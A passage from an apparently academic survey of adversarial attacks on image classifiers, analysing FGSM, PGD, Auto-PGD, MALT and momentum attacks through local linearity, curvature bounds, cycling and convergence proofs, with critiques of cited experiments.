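H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Let M be the largest value of |δᵀHδ| over all perturbations δ of size 1, with H evaluated at any point within the budget. By Taylor's theorem, the linear prediction is then wrong by at most ½Mε².

This limits how far any attack can beat the single step. Write G for the dual norm of g. The highest loss within the budget is at most L + εG + ½Mε², and the single step reaches at least L + εG − ½Mε², so no attack can beat the single step by more than Mε². The ratio of this maximum to the linear gain εG is Mε/G, which halves when the budget halves. A stronger attack can do much better than the single step only where the curvature times the budget is large relative to the gradient.

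To see this happen, suppose that changing two pixels by u and v adds

u + 0.1v − 3uv

to the loss. The gradient at the start is (1, 0.1), so FGSM raises both pixels by ε. At ε = 0.01 this adds 0.0107, and the next-best corner of the budget, (0.01, −0.01), adds only 0.0093. At ε = 0.1, FGSM adds 0.08, while (0.1, −0.1) adds 0.12. Here M = 6, so the advantage could have been at most 0.06, and it is 0.04. An iterative attack can find the better corner because it recomputes the gradient on the way.

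The two corners swap rank at ε = 1/30 because the derivative with respect to v, 0.1 − 3u, turns negative when u passes 1/30. In general, FGSM finds the exact maximum if no entry of the gradient changes sign anywhere within the L∞ budget, because the loss then never falls as a pixel moves towards FGSM's corner. This condition is weaker than linearity.

So a better attack can exist only if the loss is curved, but curvature doesn't guarantee one. On the two-pixel classifier, the linear formula predicts that the sign step with ε = 0.1 will raise the cross-entropy loss to 0.767, and the true value is 0.798. The second-order term accounts for nearly all of the difference, yet the sign step is still the best one available.

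Some of the curvature comes from the cross-entropy loss and some from the network. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, bounded the part that comes from the loss. As a function of the logits, cross-entropy has a Hessian of norm at most ½, which gives

L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂²

where z and z′ are the logits before and after the attack, and the gradient is with respect to the logits. For the step just described, the right-hand side is 0.800, very close to the true 0.798. There is no such universal limit on how sharply a network's logits can bend as the pixels change.

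### Measuring local linearity

M is hard to compute for a large network, and a network built from ReLU units has no second derivative at the points where a unit switches on or off. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the error of the linear prediction directly:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ|

The previous section's argument also holds with γ in place of ½Mε², so no attack can beat the single step by more than 2γ. Qin and colleagues searched for the maximum with 50 steps of PGD, so their values of γ may be too low.

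They measured γ on networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. It was around 10 when training used one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 when it used four or more. If these measurements are right, no attack could raise the loss on the networks trained with four or more steps by more than about 0.2 beyond what FGSM achieves. For the networks trained with one or two steps, the bound is about 20, which is too large to be informative, since a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3.

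Qin and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on γ and compared them with ordinary adversarially trained networks of the same design. Switching from a weak 20-step attack to their strongest attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 56.8% to 48.8% and the penalised network's from 54.2% to 51.1%. A more linear loss narrowed the gap between attacks, but the strongest attack also used a different loss function and targeted every wrong class, so curvature may explain only part of the difference. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes a penalty that needs less computation because it measures the same error only at FGSM's perturbation instead of searching for the worst one.

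Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compared gradients instead of losses. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average of

cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

over images x and random perturbations η within the L∞ budget. It is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction and about 0 if gradients at nearby points are almost at right angles. The two-pixel classifier scores exactly 1, because its gradient always points along (−3, 2), although γ is 0.031 at ε = 0.1. Alignment is therefore the better guide to whether FGSM picks the right direction, and γ to how much loss is at stake. As an average over random points, however, alignment can miss a bad direction that an attack would find.

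Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked alignment in a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, while they trained it on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10. For about 23 passes through the training data, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Then alignment suddenly collapsed. The network's accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so the gap between the two grew from 3.4 to 86.7 percentage points. Gradient masking explains why single-step training can do this. The episode is unusually clean evidence for comparing attacks because the architecture, the budget and both attacks stayed the same while the loss stopped being locally linear.

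The length of the step matters too. FGSM always moves to a corner of the L∞ budget, where the L2 length of the perturbation is ε√n, the longest possible. The second-order term grows with the square of this length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion shortened the FGSM step in training from 8/255 to 7/255 and stopped training before any collapse. The resulting networks averaged 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 36.4% for the full step. Adding a random starting point, which also shortens the perturbation on average, gave 45.6%. They concluded that the random start helped mainly by shortening the perturbation.

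### Networks with random weights

For networks with random weights, near-linearity is a theorem. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with k hidden units and one output:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σⱼ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ · x)

The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The weight vectors wⱼ come from a Gaussian distribution and have length close to 1. Each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the activation function. The input has length √n, so its entries are typically about 1 in size.

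For a smooth ψ, the proof uses a few bounds that all hold with high probability. The output |f(x)| is at most a constant, and so is the ratio of the output to the length of its gradient. A step of constant length along or against the gradient should therefore change the output's sign. The curvature is only about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, so when n is large it hardly affects the result of such a step. One gradient step therefore succeeds, and the perturbation is about 1/√n of the input's length. Ignoring the constant factor, that is 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for an ImageNet photograph of the usual size.

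This works for any width k that grows more slowly than exponentially in n. For ReLU units, which have no second derivative where they switch, Bubeck and colleagues instead counted the units that switch when the input moves. Few do, because the input rarely lies near a random unit's threshold, so the gradient hardly changes. They covered the region around x with a fine grid of points to show that this holds for all small perturbations at once. The ReLU theorem also requires k to be at least of order n log² n. An earlier theorem by Daniely and Schacham required many gradient steps and a network with far fewer units than inputs.

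In the experiments, a gradient step of suitable size changed the sign of the network's output for every sampled input once n and k were above 50. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, but only at larger n and k.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the result for any fixed number of layers. Their starting point was an inequality that needs no second derivatives:

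|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x) · δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ · max over ‖v‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ of ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + v)‖

To bound the right-hand side, they split the change in the gradient into one term per layer and showed that each is small. The perturbation's size is again proportional to the input's length divided by √n, but the constant factor grows exponentially with depth. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because they also proved that a suitably wide random network with at least n³ layers will, with probability at least 0.9, give nearly the same output for all inputs of equal length, and so have no adversarial examples.

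The proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ log d)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d is the largest width and C is a constant. With C = 1, ℓ = 1 and log d = 7, that is more than 10²⁰⁰ units, far too many to be practical. Experiments by Bubeck and colleagues suggest that the exponent is a by-product of the proof and that real networks need far fewer units. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer theorem to a broader class of activation functions.

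These theorems are about whether a single gradient step succeeds, but the inequality also limits how much better any other L2 attack can do. If the gradient barely changes in the region around x, no perturbation much shorter than |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ can change the sign of f, and a gradient step needs to be only slightly longer than that to change it. So on these networks, no L2 attack can succeed with a noticeably smaller perturbation than one gradient step of the right length. This is close to the kind of result called for in the 2020 complaint.

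### Trained networks

People attack trained networks, whose weights are no longer random, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. The results for Inception v3 suggest that ordinary training can destroy this near-linearity at the perturbation sizes people use. FGSM barely grew stronger on that model until ε reached 32, whereas on a linear loss the increase in loss would have grown in proportion to ε.

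Adversarial training can move a network toward or away from local linearity. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on FGSM examples, its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Bubeck and colleagues point out that such networks still fail against attacks with several steps. By contrast, the networks that Qin and colleagues trained with four or more PGD steps were close to linear. The objection therefore still applies to the theorems, but some trained networks approximately satisfy the theorems' conclusion.

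Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, proved that one part of a trained network can stay nearly linear. They assume that all the training data lie in a linear subspace, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the input space. Their network has two layers and one output, and gradient descent trains only the first layer. Each update to a weight vector is then a combination of training inputs, so it also lies in the subspace. The components of the weights at right angles to the subspace therefore keep their random initial values.

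In those perpendicular directions, the argument for random networks still works. If a perturbation of length at most R leads away from the subspace, then with high probability the perpendicular part of the gradient changes by at most

20·S·R · ( √(log(m/p)/(n − s)) + log(1/p)/m )

where m is the number of hidden units, s is the dimension of the subspace, p is the allowed probability of failure, and S limits how fast the slope of the activation function can change. The perpendicular gradient itself has at least a roughly constant length. Its relative change therefore vanishes as n grows, provided that the subspace leaves a fixed share of the dimensions free, the number of hidden units keeps pace with them, and R is small compared with √(n − s).

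The assumptions exclude most of the networks that matter here. The activation function must be smooth, with a slope that never falls below some positive value, which rules out ReLU. The network must also have a single output, so it has no set of wrong classes to choose from, and Melamed and colleagues wanted to apply the theorem to that choice. The proof also depends on training with unaltered data. Adversarial training adds perturbations that can leave the subspace, which would change the perpendicular weights.

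Melamed and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changes in two adversarially trained networks, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-100. In random directions the relative change was very small. In the direction of the gradient it was larger, with nearly the same average for both networks. They count this as support for near-linearity because the change was no larger for ImageNet, whose inputs have almost 50 times as many dimensions. But their definition of near-linearity requires the change to shrink as the dimension rises. The ImageNet test also used half the budget per pixel, which should have lowered the change anyway. The two networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how the change depends on dimension.

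### Choosing the wrong class by linearised distance

An attack on a classifier with many classes has to decide which wrong class to aim at. The targeted version of Auto-PGD within AutoAttack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. It has to skip the rest because every target takes a full run, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Melamed and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, this ranking can be wrong. If y is the predicted class, the L2 distance to the boundary with class i is

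(z_y − zᵢ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zᵢ‖₂

They describe the logit gap in the numerator as the distance to cover, and the norm in the denominator as the speed at which the attack covers it. The formula applies the same dual-norm argument to one pair of classes at a time.

Suppose the logit of class 2 is 1 below that of the predicted class, the logit of class 3 is 2 below it, and the norms of the corresponding gradient differences are 0.5 and 4. The boundary with class 2 is then 1/0.5 = 2 away, and the boundary with class 3 is 2/4 = 0.5 away. Ranking by logits puts class 2 first, although reaching it takes a perturbation four times as long. An untargeted gradient step on the cross-entropy loss combines the two directions. If they are at right angles, the step changes the label at a distance of 0.53, slightly more than the minimum of 0.5.

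MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting) computes this distance for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and runs Auto-PGD on the nine nearest. DeepFool recomputes the distance at every step, while MALT ranks the classes once, at the original image. The formula is for L2 distance, but the tests used L∞ budgets, for which the dual-norm argument would put the L1 norm in the denominator.

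Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on nine adversarially trained models.

| Dataset | ε | Models | Further drop in robust accuracy (points) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 4 | 0 to 0.07 | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 5 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, so it was at least as strong on every input at these budgets. The margin is tiny, since 0.06 points on the 5,000 ImageNet test images is three images. For CIFAR-100, Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times on each model and kept the best result, but took AutoAttack's figures from the RobustBench website. They tried to exclude luck by counting an extra broken image only if MALT had targeted a class outside the nine that AutoAttack targets.

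MALT's speed-up over AutoAttack is large but provides little evidence about linearity. In the worst case, AutoAttack needs 9,727 forward and backward passes per image and MALT needs 1,900. Square Attack uses 5,000 of AutoAttack's passes and FAB uses 2,727, and MALT runs neither. AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD stages use the remaining 2,000, about as many as MALT. Nearly all the savings therefore come from leaving out Square Attack and FAB, which Melis and colleagues found to add almost nothing on models without gradient masking.

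Running Auto-PGD on the same ImageNet model with each way of choosing targets gives better evidence for the ranking. Successful attacks came from the first-choice class more often when MALT ranked the classes than when they were ranked by logit. In two of the extra images, the classes that worked had only the 18th and 52nd highest logits, so AutoAttack never tried them. Scoring all 1,000 classes instead of 100 left the robust accuracy at 59.84%.

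The linear approximation doesn't have to be accurate along the whole path for this to work. It only has to rank a vulnerable class among the first nine. For the image whose successful target ranked 52nd, the logits changed in a visibly nonlinear way as the attack proceeded. Melamed and colleagues conjecture that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack, where a stronger attack can still succeed when a weaker one fails.

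## Repeated steps, step size and momentum

An iterative attack recomputes the gradient as it moves, so it can respond to curvature that a single step ignores. Suppose that changing two pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ adds

δ₁ + δ₂ − 2δ₁²

to the loss, and that the L∞ budget is 0.5. The second pixel should go all the way to its limit. The first should stop at 0.25, where its entry in the gradient, 1 − 4δ₁, falls to zero. The largest possible increase is therefore 0.625.

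At the unaltered image, both entries of the gradient are 1, so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.5. That takes the first pixel far past its best value, and the loss rises by only 0.5. PGD with a step size of 0.1, started here from the same image, raises the loss more.

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
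| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

From the fifth step on, the second pixel stays at its limit and the first alternates between 0.3 and 0.2. The sign of the gradient gives the direction to the peak but not the distance, so each step overshoots it. Iteration ends 0.12 higher than FGSM, but 0.005 below the peak because the step size is fixed.

With step size α, the better of the two points in the cycle is at most α/2 from the peak, so cycling reduces the increase in this example by at most 2(α/2)² = α²/2. A step of 0.02 lowers this bound to 0.0002, but the second pixel then needs 25 steps to reach its limit, and after ten steps the increase is only 0.32, well below FGSM's. With a step of 0.5, the first pixel jumps between 0.5 and 0, and the increase never gets above 0.5, however long the attack runs.

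Ordinary gradient ascent, which moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, would not cycle here. If each pixel moves by 0.1 times its gradient, the first pixel's distance from its best value shrinks by 40% at every step. But the speed depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 0.01 makes the steps of ordinary gradient ascent 100 times smaller, while the sign steps stay the same.

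### The restart experiments

The loss in this example has a single peak, but a network's loss has many, and the starting point partly determines which one PGD climbs. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times per image, and the runs ended at nearly equal losses but on widely separated peaks. Two peaks were about as far apart as two random points within the budget, and the perturbations were almost at right angles to each other. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction no single gradient step would take.

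These results limit how easily PGD could find a much higher peak. If PGD reached such a peak from a fraction q of starting points, it would miss it in all 100,000 runs with probability (1 − q)^100,000. With 95% confidence, q is therefore below about 0.003% for each image. But such a peak could still be wide. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a set of starting points that spans half the allowed range in every pixel fills only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, of the allowed volume.

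Mądry and colleagues went beyond these observations and conjectured that no first-order attack would find significantly higher losses than PGD. Restarting PGD can't test this, because an attack that chooses its steps differently may reach different peaks in the loss from the same starting points. The researchers also reported that networks trained against PGD resisted a wide range of other attacks, which is more relevant evidence but covers only the attacks they tried.

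Croce and Hein later compared Auto-PGD with PGD on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, including those that Mądry and colleagues had trained. They gave PGD momentum and 1,000 steps, and tried seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. Auto-PGD, which also uses only gradients, reached a higher average loss on every model they tested. Mądry and colleagues didn't define "significantly" higher, so it's unclear whether this result refutes the conjecture. But the result shows that PGD's final losses can be close together without being the highest a first-order attack can find.

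### A convergence proof for random networks

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that repeated gradient steps find a peak on one kind of network. It has two layers, m hidden units and one output:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ log(1 + exp(wⱼ · x))

The function log(1 + exp(u)), called softplus, is a smooth version of ReLU. The weights are random. Each entry of wⱼ comes from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/n, where n is again the number of pixel values, and each aⱼ is 1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. The attack starts at a random point within an L2 budget and tries to increase the squared error L = (y − f(x + δ))², where y is now a number, by repeating

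δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + η∇L(δₜ))

with a fixed η. Deng and colleagues also assume that the size of the error y − f stays between two positive constants everywhere within the budget.

Their theorem requires m to be at least of order n^(5/2) and ε to be below a limit of order 1/(log m)². The step size η must be below a limit of the same order and also below ε². With high probability, the attack then gets within a distance of order √η of a local maximum in on the order of 1/η² steps. That maximum lies on the surface of the L2 ball, where the perturbation uses the whole budget.

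The proof first shows that every step inside the ball raises the loss by at least a constant times η, so the attack can't stop there. On the surface, only the part of the gradient along the surface can move the attack. Deng and colleagues show that the loss has no saddle points on the surface, which are flat places other than maxima where the attack could get stuck. Near a local maximum, the steps bring the attack closer until it is within the stated distance. If η shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, the attack converges to the maximum itself, and the squared distance to it can fall roughly as 1/s, where s is the number of further steps.

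The theorem's conditions are far from those used in practice. If we set all the unknown constants to 1, the theorem requires about 17 million hidden units for an MNIST image and a budget below roughly 0.004. Even with the largest permitted η, the bound on the number of steps is about six billion. Deng and colleagues suggest that their theorem partly explains why PGD needs so few steps, but a bound this loose can't explain an attack that succeeds in ten steps. They also argue, again for random weights, that smaller inputs bring the local maxima closer together, which might partly account for the similar losses in the restart experiments.

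Deng and colleagues say the result describes the start of adversarial training, before the weights have changed much. It doesn't cover trained networks or the sign steps that people usually take in L∞. The maximum is only local, so another attack could find a higher one, and the theorem doesn't show how the attacks compare. They may differ little on random networks of this kind anyway, since one gradient step already does nearly as well as possible at small budgets.

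### Cycles

On real images, PGD with a fixed step cycles much as it does in the two-pixel example. Suppose it starts from the unaltered image with a step of ε/4. Unless a pixel reaches 0 or 1, PGD can change it by only nine different amounts, from −ε to ε. The number of possible perturbations is therefore finite, and each perturbation determines the next. PGD must eventually return to an earlier one, and from then on it repeats the same sequence.

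This argument doesn't show how soon a cycle begins, because the number of possible perturbations is enormous. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that cycles often begin early. Their version of PGD keeps a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops when a fingerprint repeats. On 12 defended models, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image, it gave exactly the same robust accuracy as the full attack.

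| Dataset | Models | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 90% to 92% on four, 42% on one |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 95% and 96% on two, 46% on one |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 96% on two, under 2% on two |

On the four ImageNet models with the largest savings, PGD stopped after a median of 72 to 88 steps, depending on the model, on images it failed to break. On images it did break, the median was three steps. In a standard run of 1,000 steps on a typical unbroken image, more than 900 would have repeated earlier steps.

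All the cycles that Doldo and colleagues observed were on the boundary of the budget, as in the two-pixel example, where δ₂ stays at 0.5. They suggest that PGD may be moving toward a higher loss outside the budget, with each step carrying it past the best allowed point. Cycles of four or more perturbations were more common on the CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet. Once a PGD run enters a cycle, further steps are useless, but another attack, or PGD from another starting point, may still find an adversarial example for the same image.

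### Shrinking the step

Auto-PGD avoids endless cycles by changing its step size. It begins with a step of 2ε, which can carry a pixel from one end of its range to the other, and checks its progress at planned points. At each of these it halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- It didn't halve the step at the last check, and the best loss so far hasn't improved since then.

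After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found. In a run of 100 steps, the checks fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores with large steps first, then makes finer and finer adjustments. With more steps, it explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

In the two-pixel example, we can apply this rule without momentum to PGD with its step of 0.1. By the first check, after 22 steps, only five have raised the loss, so the attack halves the step to 0.05 and goes back to the best point, where δ₁ is 0.3. The next step moves δ₁ to 0.25, where the loss is at its maximum.

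Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models defended against L∞ attacks. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. The models' average robust accuracy was 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that most often did best. With two other loss functions, the average gaps were 1.0 and 1.9 points. Since that PGD version had the same momentum as Auto-PGD, the improvement must come from the changing step size and the return to the best point, though the test doesn't separate those two. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on models where a constant step of 2ε was best, which Croce and Hein attribute to gradient masking.

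Doldo and colleagues got a very different result with seven CIFAR models and cross-entropy. They gave both attacks 500 steps per image and divided Auto-PGD's steps between five random starting points. PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 produced the lower robust accuracy on five of the seven models, and on four of them the gap was between 7 and 12 points. On one CIFAR-100 model, accuracy was 45.0% under PGD and 56.5% under Auto-PGD.

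Doldo and colleagues concluded that PGD is often the stronger attack, but didn't explain the gap. Dividing the steps between five starts would have weakened Auto-PGD somewhat, though Croce and Hein also gave it runs of only 100 steps in AutoAttack. Doldo and colleagues used AutoAttack's own code, but AttackBench showed that two implementations of the same attack can differ by far more than 12 points, so the gap seems more likely to come from a difference in set-up than from a real advantage of fixed steps. Croce and Hein's evidence for a small advantage of Auto-PGD is stronger because it covers more models and several PGD step sizes. The dispute shows that other parts of an experiment can easily hide an effect of one or two points.

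The experiment gives some support to Mądry and colleagues' observation about restarts. Doldo and colleagues also ran a version of PGD that jumped to a new random point whenever it detected a cycle. The jumps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points, and on two models they didn't lower it at all.

### Steps too short to reach the budget

A fixed step can also be too small. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found a case where FGSM beat PGD. They attacked small neural networks that detect phishing addresses and network intrusions from tables of numerical features, which they had scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Their measure of robustness is the average accuracy over ten budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a stronger attack gives a lower score. On the intrusion data, FGSM scored 0.713. PGD had ten steps and gave these results:

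| Step size | Greatest possible change in ten steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

Most of this follows from the middle column. Ten steps of 0.01 can't change a feature by more than 0.10, so PGD couldn't use the whole budget at six of the ten values of ε, while FGSM always uses all of it. PGD needs a step size of at least 0.03 to reach the largest budget in ten steps, and it overtook FGSM at a step size between 0.02 and 0.05. In the two-pixel example, ten steps of 0.02 also raised the loss by less than FGSM did.

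Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute PGD's weakness to clipping at small budgets, but their explanation rests on an arithmetic error. They write that ten steps of 0.01 add up to the full budget of 0.30, when the total is only 0.10. They also describe the effect as specific to scaled tabular data, but ten such steps could not reach the limit of a large budget on images either. Their remedy, a step of ε divided by the number of steps, lets PGD reach any budget, but a feature gets to its limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. A somewhat larger step leaves room to correct a mistake.

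The evidence comes from a small experiment that used a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, two datasets and a single run for each setting. But the upper limit on how far PGD can move doesn't depend on the experiment, and anyone can check it before running an attack.

### Momentum

Momentum attacks combine the current gradient with earlier ones. The best known is MI-FGSM, which won both the targeted and the untargeted attack competitions at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. With g as the gradient at xₜ, its rule is

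mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + g/‖g‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁))

The step size α is ε divided by the planned number of steps. The number μ controls how much of the earlier gradients the attack keeps. If a small bump in the loss briefly changes the sign of a pixel's gradient, the accumulated value mₜ₊₁ can keep the pixel moving in its earlier direction.

The same inertia can carry a pixel past a real peak. With five steps and μ = 1 in the two-pixel example, the first three gradients push δ₁ up to 0.3. Its gradient then turns negative, but the accumulated value stays positive for two more steps, so δ₁ finishes at 0.5. The loss rises by 0.5, no more than with FGSM and less than the 0.62 reached in five steps without momentum. If the attack continues, δ₁ still cycles, but momentum widens its range from 0.2–0.3 to 0–0.5.

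*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these attacks on a ResNet-34, the same network used to make the adversarial examples. PGD succeeded on 98.7% of images, iterative FGSM on 99.6% and MI-FGSM on 100%. These rates are too close to the maximum to show much about which attack is best at increasing the loss. People use momentum mainly because it helps adversarial examples fool other models.

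### Convergence proofs and their assumptions

Tao and colleagues explain the trouble with sign steps by rewriting them as ordinary gradient steps. Since sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ/|gᵢ|, a sign step of size α moves pixel i by its gradient times

α/|gᵢ|

This effective step size grows as the gradient shrinks, so it is largest near a peak, where it should be smallest. In the two-pixel example, the first pixel's effective step size starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.5 at δ₁ = 0.2, where the gradient has fallen to 0.2. The second derivative with respect to δ₁ is −4, so a gradient step of size 2/4 = 0.5 lands the same distance from the peak on the other side. Repeating this step produces the cycle in the table.

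One remedy is AdaGrad, an older optimisation method that scales each pixel's step by all of its past gradients:

xₜ₊₁,ᵢ = Π(xₜ,ᵢ + α gₜ,ᵢ / √(g₁,ᵢ² + … + gₜ,ᵢ²))

The sum in the denominator can't fall, so the effective step can't grow. Optimisation theory usually measures such a method by its regret, the total shortfall of all the points it visits:

Σₜ [L(x\*) − L(xₜ)]

where x\* is the best point within the budget. If the loss is concave, meaning that it never lies below a straight line drawn between two of its points, AdaGrad's regret after T steps is at most of order Σᵢ‖g₁:T,ᵢ‖₂. The norm here is the Euclidean length of the list of pixel i's gradients over the whole run. In the worst case the sum is of order n√T, so the average shortfall per step falls at least as fast as n/√T.

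In their own attack, AdaMI, Tao and colleagues put momentum in place of the gradient and use a moving average of its squares. They state a bound for the average of all the images that the attack visits, x̄:

L(x\*) − L(x̄) ≤ O(Σᵢ‖g₁:T,ᵢ‖₂ / T)

where g now stands for momentum. A parameter β sets how much of the past the moving average keeps. At β = 0, AdaMI is MI-FGSM with a step that shrinks as 1/√t. The theorem as stated puts no condition on β, but it must need one, because shrinking the step isn't enough to make sign steps converge.

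The concave loss −|δ₁ − δ₂| − 0.1|δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.6| is highest at (0.3, 0.3). At (0.1, 0) its gradient is (−0.9, 1.1), so a sign step lowers the first pixel and raises the second by the same amount. Whatever the step size, the sum δ₁ + δ₂ stays at 0.1 instead of moving towards 0.6, unless a step happens to make the two pixels exactly equal. Taking the sign discards the difference between 0.9 and 1.1, which is the only information about which way to move along the ridge δ₁ = δ₂. A small amount of momentum doesn't change this.

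Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, enforce the decrease directly. Their version of MI-FGSM drops the sign and moves each pixel by αₜdₜ,ᵢmₜ₊₁,ᵢ, where

dₜ,ᵢ = min(1/|mₜ₊₁,ᵢ|, dₜ₋₁,ᵢ)

If 1/|mₜ₊₁,ᵢ| is the smaller of the two, the pixel moves by a plain sign step of size αₜ. Otherwise it keeps its earlier scale and moves less. With αₜ proportional to 1/√t and momentum that fades over time, they prove that

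L(x\*) − L(x̄) ≤ O(1/√T)

if the loss is concave within the budget. Both analyses depend on concavity. It lets them turn the gradient at each point into a limit on how much higher the maximum can be, and it guarantees that the loss at the average image is at least the average of the losses.

The losses of real networks don't satisfy this assumption. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between the peaks that PGD found. It was convex, highest at the two ends and lower in the middle, which is impossible for a concave loss.

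For ReLU networks, we can rule out concavity without an experiment. Wherever no unit switches on or off, the logits are linear in the pixels. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss is convex in the pixels there. If it were also concave, it would be linear, and the cross-entropy of linear logits is linear only when it is constant. The loss of a ReLU network can therefore be concave over the whole budget only if it is the same everywhere, in which case no attack could raise it. Both analyses use cross-entropy, and the ResNets used to make their adversarial examples are ReLU networks.

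Both papers defend the assumption by noting that the budget is small and that a successful adversarial example has a higher loss than the original image. But a higher loss doesn't imply concavity, because the loss can also rise along a convex curve. A small budget does make the loss closer to linear, and a linear function is concave, so the bounds may hold approximately when ε is small enough. In that case, though, the Taylor bound implies that a single step is already close to the best possible attack, so a better iterative method can gain little.

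Even on a concave loss, the bounds apply to the average of the images across steps, whereas the attacks return the last image. In the two-pixel example, PGD never reaches the optimum at δ₁ = 0.25, although the two points it cycles between average to exactly that value. The experiments also use only ten steps, when 1/√T is still 0.32, and neither bound gives its constant factor.

The 2026 paper's evidence that sign steps are unstable is that the success rate of iterative FGSM fell from 37.1% after two steps to 15.5% after 20. These rates were measured on Inception v3, using adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50. The loss on the ResNet-50 may have kept rising while the extra steps fitted the perturbation too closely to that network, so the drop on Inception v3 doesn't show that the attack failed to converge on the ResNet-50. The 2025 paper has more direct evidence because it tracks the loss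 itself, which rose faster under AdaMI than under MI-FGSM. This supports the method but doesn't fix the proof.

### Reading an attack's progress

An iterative attack produces a series of images, and we might learn more from the series than from the final accuracy. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this on Fashion-MNIST with a small network of two convolutional layers. One copy had ordinary training and two had adversarial training, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images for each model and compared the loss, the cosine between gradients at successive steps, and the step at which the label first became wrong.

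The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, with mean final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.4% and 68.2%. Durgule concluded that loss curves don't reliably indicate robustness, and that the step of first failure distinguishes the models much better.

However, the comparison uses two different budgets. Durgule recorded the loss curves at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%. Models that are almost equally robust at a budget should have similar loss curves there, so the similarity of these curves isn't a failure of the measure. The comparison does show that progress at one budget can't predict robustness at a larger one.

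The gradients did differ, with an average cosine at the first step of 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust model, trained at 0.2. A steady gradient direction is therefore not a sign of robustness, but two models are too few to infer that it is a sign of lower robustness.

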